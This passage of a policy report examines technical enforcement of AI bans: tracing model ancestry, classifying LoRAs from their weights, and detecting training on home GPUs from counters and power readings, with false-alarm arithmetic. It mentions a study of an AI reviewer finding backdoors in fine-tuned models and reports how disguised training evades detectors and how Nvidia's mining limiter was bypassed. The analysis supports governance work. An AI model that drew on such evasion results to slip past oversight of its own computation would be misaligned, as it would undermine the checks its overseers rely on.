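If the law bans a model and everything derived from it, a scanner may only need to show that a file descends from that model. Someone would still have to decide how much of a banned model makes a merged model illegal. Bin Adil and Aamir can sometimes estimate the proportions. For one merge of three models in published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, they estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. Small shares are harder to detect. The weight-based method in *SELF* (2025) found 97.9% of related models at a 1% false positive rate, but it and the other methods in the comparison missed a merge containing very little of one parent.

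Checking a model's ancestry also misses abilities that pass between models without copying weights. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it also released versions of Llama and Qwen that it had fine-tuned on R1's answers. One of these had a similarity of 0.98 to a Qwen model, as measured by He and colleagues. A ban enforced by comparing weights would therefore catch it if the ban covered Qwen, but not if it covered only R1.

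The gap is wider under Britain's ban on models for producing abuse images, because section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* depends on what somebody made or adapted a model for. People usually distribute such adaptations of lawful image models as *LoRAs*, files of a few megabytes that hold only the changes to the original model's weights. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected details of 63,288 image LoRAs from one hosting platform. About 69% of those with a known parent model were for the FLUX family. A scanner that flagged everything built on FLUX would flag most of the collection, whatever each LoRA was made for.

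### What an adapted model can reveal about its training

Two recent methods examine the LoRA itself for evidence of what it was made to do. Neither generates images, which matters because even attempting to generate child abuse images is illegal in some countries, including the United States.

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) add a LoRA to its parent model, feed in random noise and record the activations, stopping before the model turns them into an image. A classifier then compares these activations with those from LoRAs of known types. Organisations with legal authority to hold abuse-image LoRAs gave the researchers access to 18, 34 and 74 of them for three parent models. The classifier recognised all of them, but for one parent model it also flagged 4.21% of the harmless LoRAs.

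The classifier would help a hosting platform decide which uploads to investigate, but it is far too inaccurate for accusing people. If 100 out of 100,000 LoRAs were illegal, it would flag those 100 and about 4,200 harmless ones, so only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they are not claiming near-perfect detection in practice.

Africa and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute identify what a LoRA was trained on without running the model. For each layer they examine, they calculate the main direction in which the LoRA changes the model's output. A simple classifier then uses these directions to identify the training subject. They built 957 harmless LoRAs on seven types of subject, including birds and human faces. Given one LoRA of a particular type and one of another, the classifier scored the first as the likelier match for that type about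 98% of the time.

A separate classifier, trained to tell whether a LoRA's subjects were children, youths or adults, did even better. When the researchers gave it 627 LoRAs unrelated to age, it never confidently put one in the wrong group. It also often recognised subjects that a LoRA would produce only in response to a special word. However, the researchers used only legal stand-ins for abuse material, and each parent model needed its own classifier.

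Knowing what an adaptation was trained on comes closer to what section 72 requires than matching it to a parent model does, but the training subject is still only evidence of a purpose. Somebody might use a LoRA trained on pictures of children to illustrate storybooks. A court would want to know what the pictures showed and why somebody used them. Suriyakumar and colleagues also point out that an adaptation's capability depends partly on how people use it, and that their method doesn't cover harm from combining several adaptations.

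A language model's purpose can be even harder to determine. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI reviewer received a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights and looked for a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. It found 40 of 47 backdoors in one set of models, but none of 48 in a set of LoRAs. When it compared the LoRAs' outputs instead, it found 41 of the 48. The reviewer's failure on the LoRA weights involved one kind of summary and two LoRA designs, so a better method might succeed. But even a perfect description of a model's abilities might not reveal its purpose, because the ability to find software flaws helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them.

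### Listing models and listing images

| | Abuse images | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What does a person check before adding an entry? | The picture | The model's origin, training or abilities |
| What ordinary changes must the scanner tolerate? | Resizing and recompression | Quantising, fine-tuning and merging |
| What does a match with an altered copy show? | Nearly the same picture | A shared ancestor, perhaps with different abilities |
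| Can the public check an entry? | No | Yes, if the model is legal to obtain for testing |

The third row matters most. A resized abuse image is still an abuse image, so a reviewer's decision about the original also applies to the copy. Fine-tuning, however, can give a harmless model an illegal purpose or turn a banned one into a tool for summarising medical notes. A list that classified models by ancestry would apply the original decision to models that no reviewer had examined.

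A list is therefore easiest to make for a ban on particular published models, especially if it covers only the original files and their quantised copies. Even then, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool cannot always distinguish a 4-bit copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. A list for section 72 would need evidence about each adaptation, and Suriyakumar and colleagues report that users of a single platform, Civitai, trained hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in one month. Reviewers could not investigate each one, so a scanner meant to catch new ones would need a classifier, which would raise false alarms.

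## Recognising training and fine-tuning on consumer hardware

Enforcing a ban on training would require software or hardware that recognises a computation rather than a file. Two products have already recognised cryptocurrency mining on home computers. Nvidia built one into its gaming cards to slow mining. Microsoft and Intel built the other to find malware that secretly mines on other people's machines.

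### Nvidia's limit on mining

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned coins by running one hashing algorithm repeatedly, usually on graphics cards. In February 2021, when these cards were in short supply, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. Wuebbling explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) that the card's driver, the software the operating system uses to control it, would detect "specific attributes" of the algorithm and limit the mining rate.

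Nvidia didn't say which attributes it meant, but the algorithm was distinctive. It constantly read small pieces of data from unpredictable places in a table of several gigabytes. Every miner also had to do the same calculation, because the network rejected any other answer. The limiter therefore had a fixed target, which a detector of AI training would not have.

Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would protect the limiter, according to TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. Nvidia itself caused the first serious failure in March 2021, when it released a test driver containing internal code that switched the limiter off on some cards, as it admitted in TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*. Nvidia withdrew the driver and later added the limiter to newly made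 RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*.

Developers of mining software first got cards with Nvidia's mining limiter back to about 70% of full speed. In early May 2022, 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the company NiceHash restored full speed on many cards. An RTX 3080 Ti went from 85–88 million hashes a second to 117 million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080 Ti*. NiceHash soon got two newer cards with a revised limiter to 90% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Nvidia dropped the limiter later that year, after Ethereum stopped using mining, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*.

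The limiter partly worked for Nvidia, because a card that mines slowly for a year is a worse investment for a miner. A government that wanted to prevent dangerous training would gain less from a year's delay. Once NiceHash had done the difficult work of removing the limiter, miners only had to download its program. Some other programs that supposedly removed the limiter contained malware, and any unpopular restriction on home computers would probably create the same risk.

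### Security software that finds hidden mining

Criminals sometimes infect computers with programs that mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. In April 2021 Microsoft added a detector for these programs, developed with Intel, to its business security software. Intel's processors contain a performance monitoring unit, which counts low-level events as instructions run. Mining repeats the same arithmetic, which produces a recognisable pattern of counts. When activity passes a threshold, a trained model checks for that pattern.

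Microsoft says scrambling the malware's code doesn't affect the detector, because the processor still has to do the mining. The detector also works when the malware runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel explains that the monitoring unit sits below the operating system and applications.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the detector is on by default wherever Microsoft Defender Antivirus is running on a PC with an Intel Core processor from about 2015 or later, including home computers. A ransomware detector using the same method followed in 2022. Recognising an activity from hardware measurements is therefore already routine on personal computers.

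Detecting AI training would be a large step beyond detecting cryptocurrency mining. The Intel detector monitors the main processor, while most training runs on the graphics card. Microsoft's announcement also gives no error rates. Some owners mine deliberately, which is legal in most countries. Their mining involves the same arithmetic as a criminal's, so security software needs other evidence to tell the two apart, such as how the program arrived and what else it does.

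### What training does differently

When a language model processes a token, the graphics card does roughly two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. This is the *forward pass*, and inference consists only of this. In training, the software then compares the output with the right answer and works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. This *backward pass* takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which brings the total to the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. An *optimiser update* then changes the weights, and the cycle repeats.

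Rahman and Tajdari point out that training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. Total energy alone can't identify training, because running inference for three times as long would use about the same amount. The card's power draw over time is more informative. It dips briefly during an optimiser update, because the update mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic.

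Training on many cards creates another, stronger rhythm in power use, because the cards alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second. A home computer with one card has no such exchange. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a single data-centre card and found that the training cycle changed its power draw by only about 0.4%.

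A game, by contrast, redraws the picture dozens of times a second, and the work varies with the scene. But modern gaming cards can also run AI during play. Nvidia's DLSS, for example, uses a neural network to sharpen the picture, so a detector would have to distinguish training from a mixture of graphics and inference.

Some inference also closely resembles training. Rahman and Tajdari looked at how much arithmetic a data-centre card did for each byte it moved to or from memory. Of 286 configurations that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training, so a simple rule based on that ratio would have wrongly flagged more than a third.

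### Nine readings a second apart

Rahman and Tajdari instead trained a classifier on how a card's measurements change over time. They used nine counters that Nvidia's cards already provide:

- how busy the processor and the memory are (two counters)
- how much memory is in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two counters)
- data sent to and received from the rest of the computer (two counters)

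Software reads all nine once a second without measurably slowing the card. The counters contain nothing about the model's weights or the training data.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics card, three of them consumer products: an RTX 4050 in a laptop, an RTX 5080 and an RTX 5090. The runs comprised 867 of training, 421 of them disguised as something else, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as mining, scientific computing and 3D rendering. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it repeated. The classifier, a *random forest*, combined the outputs of 400 decision trees, each of which applied a series of yes-or-no tests to those statistics.

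It classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the windows to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy.

The harder question was whether it could recognise training that somebody had tried to hide. Over five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to detect them. It caught every disguise it had been trained on. They also tested it on each type of disguise after leaving that type out of its training, which is closer to what a regulator would face:

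| Type of disguised training, new to the classifier | Share detected |
|---|---|
| On several cards | 99.6–100% |
| On one card | About 94% on average |
| On one card, by somebody who had studied an earlier version of the classifier | 43–87% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to a scanner on home computers. Rahman and Tajdari describe the situation in that row as a disaster for a regulator, because somebody would have had to steal the classifier. But if the classifier ran on everyone's computer, anyone could study it without stealing it, as outsiders did with Apple's NeuralHash. A regulator could keep the classifier on a server, but every computer would then have to send the server a continuous record of its activity.

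The classifier was also often inaccurate when the researchers trained it on one consumer card and tested it on another model, and its accuracy frequently fell below 50% on data-centre cards. However, when they tested it on each of the three consumer cards after training it on the other eight models, it scored 100% every time. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a variety of cards, but perhaps not from every model on sale.

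The tests leave out much of what people do at home. The listed workloads include no video games, although games are the main reason people buy these cards. The tests also covered only Nvidia cards, but people can also train models on Macs and other companies' cards. The false positive rate on home computers could be higher or lower than 3.06%.

### Measuring the power cable

A computer's owner controls the software that reads the counters and could send a regulator false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried a measurement that doesn't depend on that software. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a data-centre card, and took about ten million readings a second.

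Researchers made 930 five-second recordings of training and inference with 17 open-weight models and of 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier put 97% of the recordings in the right category, even though it had not seen the models before. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. Much cheaper equipment might be enough, because accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one reading in 256.

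The researchers then disguised training in four ways, each of which made it 28–69% slower for the models they report. They tested the classifier on each disguise without having trained it on that one. It still caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48–88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after they added a rule specifically to detect the dip in power.

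These results are promising for data centres, where inspectors could install probes and return to check them. At home, somebody would have to open each computer, fit a probe and make sure the owner left it alone. Measuring the electricity supply to the whole house would be less intrusive but probably useless, because the 0.4% change that Kimpson and colleagues measured is a watt or two, while a kettle uses 2,000 watts or more. They also found that other repetitive work could set off their detector.

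A smart plug might be a useful compromise. Rahman and Tajdari used one to measure the power drawn by their whole RTX 5080 computer during 49 tests. For ordinary work, the power at the wall closely followed the power the card reported. A plug could therefore help reveal false readings, although the owner could bypass it by using another socket.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that does not require a definition of training. The operator declares what work a GPU will do, inspectors record its supply current while it does that work, and a detector flags any current that differs from the recording. In a test on one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

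This could suit a company that runs the same service all day, but people at home don't declare their work in advance. A newly installed game might look like a violation. Even if the false alarm rate were the same at home, 100 million cards used for three hours a day would produce about 34 million false alarms daily. That figure is very rough because the rate is based on a single false alarm.

### Putting the monitor inside the card

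To stop a card's owner from faking the readings, Rahman and Tajdari's hardware-enabled mechanism would have to read the counters in a way the owner can't alter, sign the readings so that nobody can replace them on the way to the regulator, and check that the monitoring software is genuine when it starts.

Current graphics chips provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust, according to Saleh K. (2026) in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms and considers the existing counters the weakest form of on-chip metering against an adversary, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and then another four years would pass before enough of the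 new chips were in use. Consumer cards could take longer, since many people keep an old card for years and a ban might encourage them to keep it even longer.

A card could also restrict training instead of reporting it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses digital licences that the chip itself checks. Without a valid licence, the chip would slow down or refuse some operations. A gaming card could in principle run games normally but need a licence for fast training.

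*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulated circuits that could slow AI workloads. Cutting one type of on-chip memory to an eighth reduced performance by about 80% when a language model was reading a prompt, but hardly affected it when the model was writing an answer. The circuits would add very little to the chip. However, the simulation used a data-centre card running inference, and the design relies on another system to decide when to slow the card.

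Slowing is also a weak way to stop small jobs. An 80% cut in speed makes a task take five times as long, which would ruin a training run that already needed months. But a half-hour job would take only two and a half hours, and someone could leave it running overnight.

Nvidia has already sold a consumer card with reduced AI performance. The RTX 5090D, made for China to comply with American export rules, has the same main specifications as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia rates its AI performance 29% lower, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. One forum user reported that the card locks itself about three seconds after detecting some AI work or cryptocurrency mining, but this is unconfirmed. The 29% reduction applies to all AI work, so the card doesn't need to recognise training, but it also slows lawful work as much as unlawful work.

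### False alarms on 100 million cards

Suppose that the counters were secure and the classifier performed as well on home computers as it did in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. Suppose also that a country has 100 million graphics cards, that one in 10,000 is breaking a ban on training, and that the classifier gives one verdict on each card. The base-rate formula then gives these results:

| | Cards | Flagged |
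|---|---|---|
| Breaking the ban | 10,000 | 9,890 |
| Not breaking the ban | 99,990,000 | About 3,060,000 |

Only about 1 in 310 alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 300 times lower, or roughly 1 in 10,000.

Assuming one result per card understates the number of false alarms, because the 3.06% false-positive rate applies to each 30-second window. Three hours of daily use contain 360 windows, so an average owner would set off about 11 false alarms a day. A regulator would therefore have to wait for many flagged windows before acting. This would filter out occasional mistakes, but users of a program that regularly resembles training could still be flagged every time they ran it.

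The true rate for ordinary work may be lower than 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari report no mistakes on undisguised runs when they trained the classifier on all nine types of card. But they recorded only 537 runs that were not training. Even if the classifier got every one right, its error rate could be 1 in 200, which would produce about 500,000 false alarms among 100 million cards.

### How much a home card can train

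Waiting for more evidence would work well against a very long training run, but such runs are not realistic on a home computer. At a top gaming card's theoretical speed of roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the jobs below would take:

| Training job | Operations | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with 26 billion weights on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 13 minutes |
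| Reaching the EU's threshold for models presumed to pose systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 1,600 years |
| Reaching the threshold at which American developers had to report a run from 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶ | About 16,000 years |

At half that speed, which is more realistic, a single gaming card would take more than 30,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A card 1,000 times faster would still take more than 30 years. Scanning individual gaming cards is therefore unnecessary to stop a single owner from training a leading model from scratch. Many owners could pool their cards, but home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

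Fine-tuning is the realistic target, and it is much harder to detect. At half speed, the job in the first row would take less than half an hour, or about 53 windows. A regulator who waited for several hours of suspicious activity would miss it.

Limited memory also leads home users to use the type of training that is hardest to recognise. A common way of fine-tuning all of a model's weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with seven billion weights would need 112 gigabytes, while the RTX 5090 has 32. People with a single card usually train LoRAs instead, which involves updating far fewer weights and leaves a fainter trace. Disguised LoRA training had the lowest detection rates in both Rahman and Tajdari's tests and Gargiulo and Kulp's.

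### Lawful training looks the same

Even a detector that never mistook other work for training would mostly flag people who had done nothing wrong. People fine-tune models at home to write in a particular style, draw a cartoon character or sort their company's documents. In the article announcing Nvidia's mining limiter, Wuebbling listed deep learning among the ordinary uses of the company's gaming cards.

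Suppose that 1% of the 100 million cards are used for lawful training and another 10,000 are used for banned training. A detector that identified training perfectly would flag 1,010,000 cards, 99% of which would be used lawfully. Better measurements would not help, because the counters do not show what a model is learning. Training an image model on photographs of birds draws about the same power as training it on abuse images.

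The counters do not capture content, which protects privacy, as Rahman and Tajdari point out, but it also means that somebody would have to examine the training data or the finished weights to find out whether a flagged job was illegal. The classifiers that recognise a LoRA's subject from its weights might help narrow the search, but they would need access to the owner's files, so the system would then be scanning content.

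A training detector would also miss many people who break a law such as Britain's section 72, which covers possession as well as making. Someone who downloads an illegal LoRA and uses it to generate pictures has only run inference. Merging two existing models can produce a new one without any training.

The detector would be better suited to a law that banned all unlicensed training at home, because the training would then be the offence. If the same million people kept training without a licence, about 25% of the alarms would be correct at the measured error rates, compared with 0.3% in the first example. But almost all of that improvement would come from criminalising people who now train models lawfully.
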